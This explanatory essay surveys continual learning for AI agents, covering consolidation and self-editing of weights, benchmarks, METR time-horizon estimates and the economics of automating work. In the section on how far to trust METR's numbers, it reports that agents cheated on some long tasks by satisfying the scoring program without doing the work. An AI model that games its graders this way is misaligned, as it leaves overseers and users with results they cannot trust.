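*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn the information in a model's context into lasting knowledge. It compares current models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and can follow the present conversation but cannot form new long-term memories. A standard transformer has no way to transfer information from the attention mechanism, which works with the current context, to the layers that hold general knowledge.

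Their design puts in a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. One block might change every thousand tokens and the next every hundred thousand (the numbers here are only for illustration). Each block saves up its corrections over its interval and applies them together at the end. Fast blocks pick up new material quickly and also lose it quickly, and slow blocks do the reverse. If a fast block is about to overwrite something, the system should first have moved it somewhere slower. That is the job of the "sleep" phase, when the model receives little or no new input. It has two parts:

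1. In consolidation, the system switches on unused parameters in a slower block. It then trains the enlarged network to reproduce what the smaller one had learned. The new knowledge goes into new weights, and the older weights stay stable. This is the remedy of adding fresh weights, repeated periodically.
2. In "dreaming", the model generates its own practice material, with the emphasis on what it has recently learned, and trains on it by reinforcement learning without human supervision. The system also combines parts of the network that don't normally work together, in the hope of linking new knowledge with old.

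Behrouz and colleagues tested the framework on absorbing facts, learning from a few examples, understanding long texts and continual learning, and reported that sleep helped. Two drawbacks seem hard to avoid. The network has to grow to make room, and a model that writes its own exercises can reinforce its own errors. The design also requires a different architecture, so a developer couldn't simply switch it on in an existing model.

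### Models that edit their own weights

The weight-changing methods described so far all leave the adjustment to an algorithm. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues showed in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a strong language model could make the adjustment by reasoning about the weights. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, at mathematics. Astra found a fault that made the small model repeat itself endlessly and corrected it by editing 0.016 per cent of the weights. The small model's score on a standard set of problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

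Later that month, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model do this to itself. They gave Qwen3.5, with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. The model could read and change its weights by writing Python code, and could run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited version with the original on the same problems. The software blocked all ordinary training. It tested a proposed edit once on problems held in reserve, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

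The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 problems the model had not seen. This is a real and rather surprising result, but it is a long way from learning a job:

- In five of the first eight sessions the model withdrew its edit and changed nothing.
- Every session started from the original weights. The edit from the eighth session replaced the earlier ones and did not build on them, so the rising score is the best of several separate attempts, not an accumulation of lessons.
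- The winning edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type. Its main effect was that fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. The model got better at finishing, and there is no sign that it learned new mathematics.
- Smaller models in the same family failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

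Fan and colleagues also had the model repair a deliberately damaged copy of itself. The copy solved no problems before the repair and 33.0 per cent afterwards, compared with 58.5 per cent for the intact model. The intact model did the reasoning, so the damaged copy was not repairing itself. Both experiments dealt with general faults that show up in thousands of practice questions. Writing a single fact such as "this landlord invoices twice" directly into the weights would be a different task, because the model would have to find where the fact belongs and add it without disturbing nearby ones.

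### Context and weights compared directly

Most of these methods have their own tests, so their scores are hard to compare. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* compares several of them on the same test. The researchers gave a Qwen model with 9 billion weights 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in one code library, using a set of file-handling apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to one financial database. They ran each set of tasks in five different orders and scored only the attempts the agent made before getting any feedback on a task. The score therefore measures whether experience with earlier tasks helps on a new one, which the repeated bank tasks did not measure.

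The agent learned through context by keeping full records of earlier attempts in its window. It learned through weights by training a LoRA adapter with either reinforcement learning or self-distillation. In reinforcement learning, the agent made 16 attempts at a task, and the algorithm strengthened the behaviour in those that scored above the group's average. In self-distillation, a copy of the model that could see a successful attempt or the feedback taught a copy that couldn't. The average success rates below are for the best way of choosing which records to keep.

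| Weight updates | No records kept | Records kept in context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Self-distillation | 27.1% | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Keeping records improved results far more than either form of training. Adding reinforcement learning to record-keeping gained another 2.2 points, a small gain given the two averages' standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. The combination looks better where the agent also kept records of failed attempts and stopped adding records once it reached its limit. In that setup, reinforcement learning added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 task sequences.

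Judging from the logs, records and reinforcement learning might complement each other. Agents with records stopped looking up things they already knew, such as how an app worked, but they also began to skip checks that each new task still required. In the database setting, they increasingly submitted queries without running them first. Reinforcement learning brought much of that checking back, presumably because unchecked answers failed more often and so received less reward.

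I think these results are the best evidence so far that context works better for short runs of work. They are weaker evidence about work that lasts for years. The sequences had between 21 and 44 tasks, and in the longest one, the database setting, weight updates alone did slightly better than records alone, at 33.1 against 32.7 per cent. As records accumulate, they have to share a limited context window, whereas weights don't fill up in the same way. However, the main comparison did not test whether retraining made the agents worse at anything else, so it leaves out any harm from forgetting.

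### What the benchmarks measure

To measure gain, Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026, runs the same model twice, with and without what it has accumulated, and takes the difference:

gain = success rate with experience − success rate without it

An agent that has worked out how a database is organised, for example, should need far fewer queries to answer the next question about it. According to *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time*, which borrows this measure, one finding from the benchmark was that simply replaying the raw history could beat purpose-built memory systems. That is awkward for anyone selling such a system. (A different benchmark called CL-bench tests how well models apply knowledge that someone supplies in the prompt, and the two are easy to mix up.)

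*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles. Each task is a series of five assignments, with later ones drawing on earlier ones. In one task, an engineer at a chip company compares the firm's old processor design with the current version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix, prepares a security review and writes a notice to customers. The agents work with real files and 19 simulated applications, such as email and shared drives. An assignment has about 27 criteria on average, and the agent must meet all of them to move on to the next. If it fails, all remaining assignments in that task also count as failures.

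The researchers tested 17 combinations of eleven models and four harnesses. They ran each combination through the whole exam twice, once with one try per assignment and once with a second try after feedback that named only the broad area of the fault. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, completing 42.2 per cent of assignments with one try and 47.7 per cent with two. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, going from 27.0 to 40.2 per cent, while GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex went from 27.8 to 33.2 per cent. The median gain was 5.3 percentage points, and one combination did slightly worse with two tries.

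Those 5.3 points measure how much a hint and another try helped the agents, not how much they learned from experience. A student who remembers nothing from last month can still correct an essay after the teacher has marked it. To isolate learning, the researchers would have to wipe the agent's memory before each task and compare the results, which *Continual Learning Exam* leaves for later work.

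A rough calculation gives some evidence of whether experience on earlier assignments helped. With two tries allowed, the median pass rate on the first of a ladder's five assignments was 62.5 per cent. An agent with the same chance on every assignment would complete the ladder 9.5 per cent of the time (0.625⁵). The actual median was 8.3 per cent, close to what we would expect if earlier experience made no difference. The later assignments have more criteria and are probably harder, which could hide some learning, and these are medians across very different systems. Still, an agent that was learning the job quickly should score well above 9.5 per cent.

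The same six models averaged 28.2 per cent in a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8 per cent in one called OpenClaw, with two tries in each. Some of the difference may come from better memory and some from better handling of files and tools, but the exam can't show how much each contributed. A developer can evidently improve an agent a lot without changing the model.

### What products do, what it costs and who gets the lesson

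Released products learn mainly through stored material. *Continual Learning Exam* describes memory and skill features of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on October 27, 2026, still described language models as largely static once deployed.

These studies don't give a cost per user, but their figures allow some estimates. Notes are cheap to write. In StepLearn's browser tests, the small model that wrote them accounted for $1.70 of the $31.10 total. The larger cost comes from reading the notes, because the model's input is charged each time. Zhao and colleagues put the price of input to GPT-5-mini at $0.40 per million tokens. At that price, an agent that reads 10,000 tokens of notes at each of 1,000 steps would add $4 to the cost, or less if the provider discounts repeated text. A leading model would cost several times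 more.

With weight updates, the cost comes up front instead. In the same study, training the Qwen model for the browser tasks cost $59.60 with ordinary fine-tuning and $76.00 with the majority-vote method, and the lessons then added nothing to the price of each answer. A firm could afford that, but it is expensive for a single user on a cheap subscription, especially if the training has to happen every week. The figures also exclude the checks that each new version needs for lost abilities and unsafe behaviour. Giving each customer a separate LoRA adapter would keep storage down, because all customers could share one base model.

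Learning from feedback can be expensive if the model has to redo the work. In *Continual Learning Exam*, giving Claude Opus 5 a second try raised the cost of the whole exam from $411 to $721 and produced 33 more completed assignments. Each extra assignment cost about $9.40, compared with $1.60 for each one completed in the single-try run.

How far a lesson spreads depends on where it is stored. A lesson held only in the context window helps one session. A private memory helps one user's later sessions, and a customer's adapter helps every copy that loads it. Retraining the base model can bring the lesson to everyone, but only when the developer releases the result. A shared memory store can spread a lesson both quickly and widely. The one in *Learning on the Job* makes a lesson available to every connected agent, even if the agents run on different models.

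The researchers tested this by having each model read the rules the other had written. With Claude Sonnet 5's rules, Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9 per cent of attempts, up from 17.0 per cent while it was building up its own rules. That was also higher than the 24.8 per cent Sonnet scored with no memory. Rules from Mistral, the weaker model, raised Sonnet's score to 31.4 per cent. This shows that lessons can pass between models, but both were working on the same 97 tasks that had produced the rules, so the test does not show that the lessons extend to new problems. Sharing rules also spreads mistakes, and a rule that is right for one bank may be wrong for the next, much as the boundary rule was wrong for other bugs.

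A new model can read the old model's notes immediately, which is another advantage of notes for a firm that expects to change models every few months. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so the firm would have to train a new adapter after each upgrade.

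## How language models became agents

Every method of continual learning requires experience, and a model that only answers questions gets little of it. In spring 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, enthusiasts began writing programs that ran it in a loop so that it could pursue a goal over many steps. Those programs mostly failed, but agents still use the same basic loop.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

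The game designer Toran Bruce Richards wrote AutoGPT, which soon topped the rankings on the code-sharing site GitHub. *On AutoGPT*, a newsletter essay from that April, describes how GPT-4 generated, ranked and carried out tasks, while plug-ins let it browse the web and an outside memory kept track of what it had done. A user gave the program a goal, such as finding the best accounting software for a small firm, and it worked in a loop. On each pass, it sent GPT-4 the goal, a list of available commands and a record of events so far. GPT-4 had to reply in a fixed format, with its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search. The program carried out the command and added the result to the record, so GPT-4 could revise the plan on the next pass. The user could approve each command or let the program run unattended.

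The venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima created BabyAGI and had GPT-4 write the code. The program kept a list of tasks and used separate prompts to have the model carry out the top task, propose new tasks based on the result, and reorder the list. The original version could only write text, so if the top task was "research the competitors", GPT-4 wrote down what it already knew about them.

Enthusiasts suggested giving AutoGPT goals such as ending world hunger. Someone connected it to bitcoin wallets, and the software entrepreneur Amjad Masad proposed making money as the ultimate test of an agent. A variant called ChaosGPT had instructions to destroy humanity. *On AutoGPT* found almost no actual accomplishments. Some users got market research done faster than in a chat window, but most of the reported successes were things GPT-4 could do without AutoGPT.

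The programs repeated steps, strayed from their tasks and left work half finished. The small context window probably explains much of the repetition. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens, which a few web pages would fill, so the programs soon had to shorten the record of earlier steps. Once an agent's first price search was missing from that record, the agent might run the same search again.

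AutoGPT included its goal in every prompt, but each result gave the model ideas for further tasks. If a page about accounting software mentioned tax rules, the model might decide to summarise them, and nothing in the program would flag this as a detour. Mistakes also compounded. If the agent recorded a monthly price as a yearly one, it would rank the products by the wrong figure and base its report on that ranking, without going back to the seller's page to check.

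*On AutoGPT* was too hopeful in calling the looping easy to fix and predicting large jumps in ability from better memory, tools and prompts, even without a better model. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later ran GPT-4 in its own harness, the model still managed only tasks that take a person a few minutes.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have since replaced the programs of 2023. Their developers trained the underlying models for this kind of work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

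### Early agents that kept their lessons

Two research systems from 2023 added a simple kind of continual learning to the loop. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, an agent that failed a task wrote a short account of what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. Reflexion solved 91 per cent of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4 alone. On another set it did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone, largely because the tests it wrote for itself sometimes passed faulty code. This is the problem of unreliable self-judgement that Greenblatt raised. Each account also covered only one task, so it helped the agent retry that task but did little for the next one.

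Voyager, an agent built by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, played the video game Minecraft and stored what it learned as code. GPT-4 chose a goal slightly beyond what the agent could already do, wrote a short program to achieve it, ran the program and revised it in response to errors. GPT-4, prompted separately, then judged whether the goal had been met. If it had, Voyager saved the program in a library, where later programs could call it. Once it had a program for gathering wood, for example, it could use that program as a single step in making a pickaxe. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. When the researchers removed the success check, the number of items fell by 73 per cent.

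Neither system changed the model's weights. The written memories and skills in current products descend from the same two ideas, although most office work lacks the quick, clear feedback that Minecraft provides.

### Why long tasks are hard

Stored code has another advantage, which is that it leaves fewer steps for the model to get wrong. Suppose a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. Then

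P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right completes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes 90 per cent of such tasks. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is n = ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the success rate per step. This is 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. An improvement that would hardly show up in a test of single answers therefore makes an agent capable of tasks ten times as long.

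The weak point of this model is the assumption that one failure ruins everything. A bookkeeper who mistypes an invoice usually finds out when the ledger disagrees with the bank statement, and then corrects it. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and repairs a share r = 0.9 of its mistakes, it completes 90 per cent of 100-step tasks. It succeeds as often as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. Repairs take extra steps, though, and some errors, such as a payment to a fraudster, may be impossible to undo.

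Even the second formula wrongly treats steps as independent. Once AutoGPT had gone round in a circle, it was more likely to do so again. A wrong assumption at the start can spoil every later step, while an agent that finds the right approach early may have little trouble with the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

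METR runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had a 50 per cent chance of success on each run of these tasks, only about 3 per cent of them would have had the same result in all six runs (2 × 0.5⁶). About two thirds did. So whether GPT-5 failed at this length depended mostly on the task, and much less on bad luck at some step. Making each step a little more reliable will not help with a task the agent doesn't know how to approach.

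### Training, tools and longer memory

GPT-4 had learned to continue text and answer questions, but its training probably contained few examples of an agent noticing at step 40 that step 12 was wrong. Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks can provide that practice. The developer gives the model an environment, such as a code library with a bug, and lets it attempt the whole task repeatedly. A program scores each attempt, perhaps by running a set of tests. Many successful attempts include a mistake and its correction, so this training can raise r as well as p.

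Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits it with driving AI's gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take months to show.

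In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt noted that developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. He had thought this might produce models able to do eight-hour software tasks by then. Progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than its historical rate, but there was no very large jump.

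The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer can easily increase its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold when that spending is 1 per cent of the budget. At 20 per cent, a tenfold increase would cost twice the budget. This limit seems real, but the figures METR published in November 2026 show no slowdown yet.

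Tools and harnesses improved at the same time. AutoGPT relied on a model made for conversation to write commands in a fixed format, and a badly formed reply could stall it. Developers now train models to call tools directly, and the tools return exact information, such as which test failed and on which line. *Continual Learning Exam* found large differences between harnesses, so the harness still matters a good deal. METR tries new models on a small set of practice tasks before choosing a harness.

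Context windows grew from GPT-4's 8,000 tokens to a million or more, so an agent can keep most of a long job in context before the harness has to compress the record.

It is hard to say how much each of these changes contributed, because they depend on one another. An agent can't practise a thousand-step task if its context window holds only fifty steps. But GPT-4 did poorly in METR's later harness, which suggests that better software around the old model would not have been enough.

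### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon, which most people now use to measure this progress. METR estimates the 50 per cent horizon as follows:

1. It collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.
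3. It runs the agent on each task six times and checks for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. It fits a curve to the results and reads off the length at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent.

With t for the length of a task, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the formula gives one half. The 80 per cent horizon is h / 4^(1/β), so a model with h = 16 hours and β = 1 would have an 80 per cent horizon of four hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports estimates close to this for leading models, with at least 16 hours at 50 per cent and three to four hours at 80 per cent. If failures had come at a constant rate, as in the formula pⁿ, the 80 per cent horizon would have been just over five hours.

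The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A large quantity of work also does not count as a long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for the two Claude models below. The latest estimate comes from METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the update's main result, citing The Information.

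| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40 hours. The result was near the top of the range she expected.

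According to Faisal, the update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. METR (2026) had estimated 4.3 months (131 days) for the period since 2023 and 6.5 months (197 days) for the whole record back to 2019. If the table's first and last rows are comparable, they also imply a doubling about every 3.5 months. But METR changed its tasks in between, so the match may be partly coincidence.

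### How far to trust the numbers

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of one 40-hour week could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could also affect the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested.

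The longest time horizons are the least certain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the number that take a person eight hours or more rose only from 14 to 31. A model that solves almost every task has too few failures to show where its limit lies. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The November update adds much longer tasks, but the human times for most of them are estimates.

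According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of agents' apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agents had cheated by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work.

Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may also add a different amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend look less impressive and the recent part more impressive.

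The most serious doubt is about what kind of work the tasks represent. METR bases its human times on capable newcomers, who may need a day for something a colleague familiar with the project would finish in an hour or two. The November update also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design tests that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff found none of the designs good enough. Even so, Newsroom America reports some progress, with METR rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier the models had been "clearly below the bar".

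AI companies' internal data show a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. These results suggest a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours on the company's own work, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

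In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compares models' horizons on real tasks with estimates based on METR's chart, both at 80 per cent success. He calculates that the horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. Naam derived these estimates from the models' scores on a general index of ability, not from direct measurements.

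An 80 per cent horizon is also hard to measure reliably on real work. If one in five of the tasks that staff hand over is impossible or too vaguely described, even a perfect agent will fail 20 per cent of them, and its 80 per cent horizon will fall to zero. Naam's critics pointed to impossible tasks, which could account for a good part of the 33-fold gap but would not explain why agents did so much better on training-run checks than on difficult code. A reasonable reading is that METR's trend holds for well-specified work that software can check, and that a horizon of a week overstates what an agent can do with an ordinary week's work.

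### Computer use

METR's agents mostly type commands and read text, but office staff spend much of their time in graphical programs. In computer use, an agent receives screenshots and sends back clicks and keystrokes, so in principle it can operate any program a person can.

In June 2025, Patel expected computer-use agents to develop slowly. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him that reliable ones would exist by the end of 2026. He bet against it, mostly because of how such agents have to learn. An agent may work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it has done the job correctly, so each piece of feedback takes a lot of computation, and processing images adds to it.

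There was also no large archive of people using software, as there is of text. Patel quoted the company Mechanize, which compared this to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. His other reason was that even simple ideas take a long time to get working. By his count, OpenAI took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, its first model trained to reason at length, and he thought computer use was a much harder problem.

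Patel recognised that he could be wrong about the data. Training on text might already have taught models a lot about how interfaces work, and a model good at programming could build millions of practice interfaces. Progress on short tasks was fast. In mid-2025, METR put the time horizon for graphical computer use at only about two minutes, far below that for software. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday desktop work, compared with 72.4 per cent for people. The shortage of data evidently mattered less than Patel feared. His argument about slow feedback has not been tested in the same way, because most of these tasks take a person only minutes.

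Patel's test was whether an agent could prepare and file a small firm's tax return. The agent would have to go through emails, online orders and chat messages, download receipts from websites, and write to anyone who had not yet sent an invoice. It would also decide which purchases were business expenses and ask the owner about doubtful cases. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do all this as well as a competent general manager could in a week. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 from systems that still could not finish such a job.

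So far that looks about right. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models late in 2026 on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The best system in *Continual Learning Exam* also failed more than half of its assignments. Both tests require more than clicking and typing, but so does real work such as preparing a tax return. Agents can now operate a computer well enough for many short jobs, but results on long jobs do not yet show the reliable agent that Douglas and Bricken expected by the end of 2026.

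A week-long tax return is also harder than a week-long METR task, which comes with complete instructions and doesn't require anyone to answer an email. Kokotajlo allowed for this in his reply to Patel, suggesting that the tax return might require a horizon of a month instead of a week. Going from a week to a month takes about two doublings, or seven to eight months at the latest rate, if the trend for software tasks also holds for paperwork.

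## Why replacing a worker pays more than assisting one

An agent that could prepare a small firm's tax return by itself would be worth far more to its developer than a program that helped an accountant do it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the firm spends $500 a year on accounting software and $4,000 on its accountant. The developer of a better program can compete for the $500, but the developer of an agent that replaced the accountant could charge several times the price of the software and still save the firm money. The second premise of the argument for learning agents is that, across the whole economy, a developer's earnings are limited by wages if its product replaces workers, but by software budgets if it only assists them.

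### The wage bill

US employees received about $15 trillion in pay and benefits in 2024, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. For the same year, the International Labour Organization estimated that workers, including the self-employed, received about 52 per cent of the world's income. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) gives world output as $120 trillion a year, which would put labour's share at roughly $63 trillion. A developer that captured 1 per cent of that $63 trillion would take in about $630 billion a year. But much of labour's share pays for physical work, which an agent at a computer can't do.

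Anthropic has reportedly made this argument to investors. Nolan cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company planned to put its total addressable market, meaning the revenue it would have if it made every possible sale, at more than $30 trillion. The estimate covers all the work AI models could do. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, says that if Claude writes code from start to finish, its market is arguably the labour market for writing that code.

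The analyst Fred Hickey called the $30 trillion figure absurd, because the US economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year. That comparison is a little unfair if the estimate covers the world, but $30 trillion would still be almost half of global labour income. Uber similarly claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by counting every mile people travel by car or public transport. Anthropic's reported sales target for the end of the decade is close to $200 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of its supposed market.

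The contrast between wages and software budgets is also overstated. If a tool makes a $60,000 bookkeeper 25 per cent faster, the firm gets the same work for $48,000 worth of her time, so the tool could be worth up to $12,000 a year, which is a lot for software. But to turn the saved fifth of her week into money, the firm has to cut her hours or find her other useful work, whereas replacing her saves her whole salary and the cost of recruiting her successor.

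### The last human step

Suppose a piece of work takes a person one hour, and AI takes over a share f of it without using any of her time. She now needs only 1 − f hours, so her output per hour rises by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − f)

| Share of the job AI does | Greatest possible output per worker |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times |
| 100% | no limit from human time |

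Most of the gain from automating a job comes from the last few steps. Automating 90 per cent of the job makes a worker up to ten times as productive, and automating 99 per cent can make them up to a hundred times as productive. But a firm that wants to produce more must eventually hire more people while any step still needs a person. When every step is automated, it can instead run more copies of the agent, for as long as it has enough chips and customers.

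The formula assumes that nobody has to brief the AI, wait for it or check its work, and that customers want all the extra output. It also assumes that the human part gets no harder when the AI does the rest, which is doubtful for a bookkeeper who must explain a ledger she didn't write. A firm with a fixed number of invoices has no use for a hundredfold increase in output. It saves 90 per cent of its wage bill at f = 0.9 and 99 per cent at f = 0.99, so full automation saves only one more percentage point. The large premium on full automation therefore exists only where demand can grow enormously. Demand might grow that much for software or scientific research, but hardly for year-end accounts.

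Checking makes a large difference too. Let c be the time it takes to check the AI's part, as a fraction of the time it would take to do it. The limit becomes

1 / (1 − f + cf)

With c = 0.1, automating 90 per cent of the job makes the worker at most 5.3 times as productive, and automating 99 per cent makes her at most 9.2 times. The limit is ten, even if the AI does everything. To raise that limit, the developer has to reduce the need for supervision, for example by building an agent that stops repeating its mistakes.

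### What learning is worth

The following figures are an illustration, not data. An agent processes 1,000 invoices a month and gets 10 per cent of them wrong, and each mistake costs $20 to fix. The firm pays $2,000 a month for mistakes for as long as it uses the agent. A second agent starts out equally bad but cuts its error rate by a fifth each month, so after n months its mistakes cost

$2,000 × 0.8ⁿ

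a month. After a year the bill is about $137. Over the first twelve months the first agent's mistakes cost $24,000 and the second's about $9,300. However long the firm keeps the second agent, its mistakes will never cost more than $10,000 in total.

Twelve such improvements in a row would be remarkable. The corrections in *Learning on the Job* achieved the equivalent of one, cutting Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate by about a fifth, and they helped mostly with repeated tasks. If 40% of the invoice errors came from new situations, where earlier corrections didn't help, the monthly bill after a year would be $882 instead of $137, which is still less than half of what the firm paid at the start.

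The $20 covers fixing a mistake but not finding it. If a clerk on $30 an hour spends a minute on each invoice, review costs another $500 a month. If the agent makes seven mistakes in a thousand, she might need to check only one invoice in ten, which would cost $50. The firm can check fewer invoices only if it has good evidence that the error rate has fallen, and it would be unwise to skip the check on large payments to new accounts.

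Learning would also make customers reluctant to leave. A firm that switched after a year to a rival agent of the same quality would start again at a 10 per cent error rate. The new agent's mistakes would eventually cost the firm $10,000, while those of its current agent would cost about $700. The developer could therefore charge about $9,300 more than the rival over the life of the contract before switching became worthwhile. This assumes that customers can't take the lessons with them, which would be true of lessons stored in an adapter but not necessarily of those stored in notes. If notes continue to work better than weight updates, developers will have a weaker hold on customers than adapters would give them.

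A developer can also pay for training once and use it in many copies of an agent, whereas a firm that trains a bookkeeper has to pay again to train her replacement when she leaves. If it costs $1 million to teach an agent a country's new payroll rules, and 10,000 customers need them, the cost is $100 per customer. But the developer can't spread the cost of learning the habits of one firm's suppliers, because that knowledge is worth little to anyone else.

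### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, estimated what the difference between assisting and replacing people might mean for a whole economy. It compares two extreme scenarios, starting from identical economies in 2025 and running to 2045. In Tool World, AI can only help people. Output is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

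where K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, and α is 0.35. In Agent World, AI can also do the work itself:

Y = K^α × [A × (L + ωN)]^(1 − α)

Here, N is the number of agents, and each agent is equivalent to ω average workers, where ω is between one and ten. The agents are perfect substitutes for people.

The economy spends between 0.3 and 10 per cent of output on computing hardware to run agents. The price of hardware falls by 15 per cent a year until it reaches a hundredth of its 2025 level. More hardware supports more agents, and from some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper computing also increases the number of agents each unit of hardware can support.

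Technology advances through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive. In Agent World, agents also work as researchers, and each does at least as much as a person. Many of these quantities have no historical precedent, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Scenario | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
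|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Without any AI, the economy grew by 1.8 per cent a year. The study describes the gap in output as roughly threefold in some passages and nearly fourfold in others. The average is 3.55, but a few runs with explosive growth raise it greatly. If each world grew at its median rate, Agent World would end up only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World. In 2 per cent of the runs, Tool World grew faster, because the agents were inefficient and there was too little hardware to run many of them.

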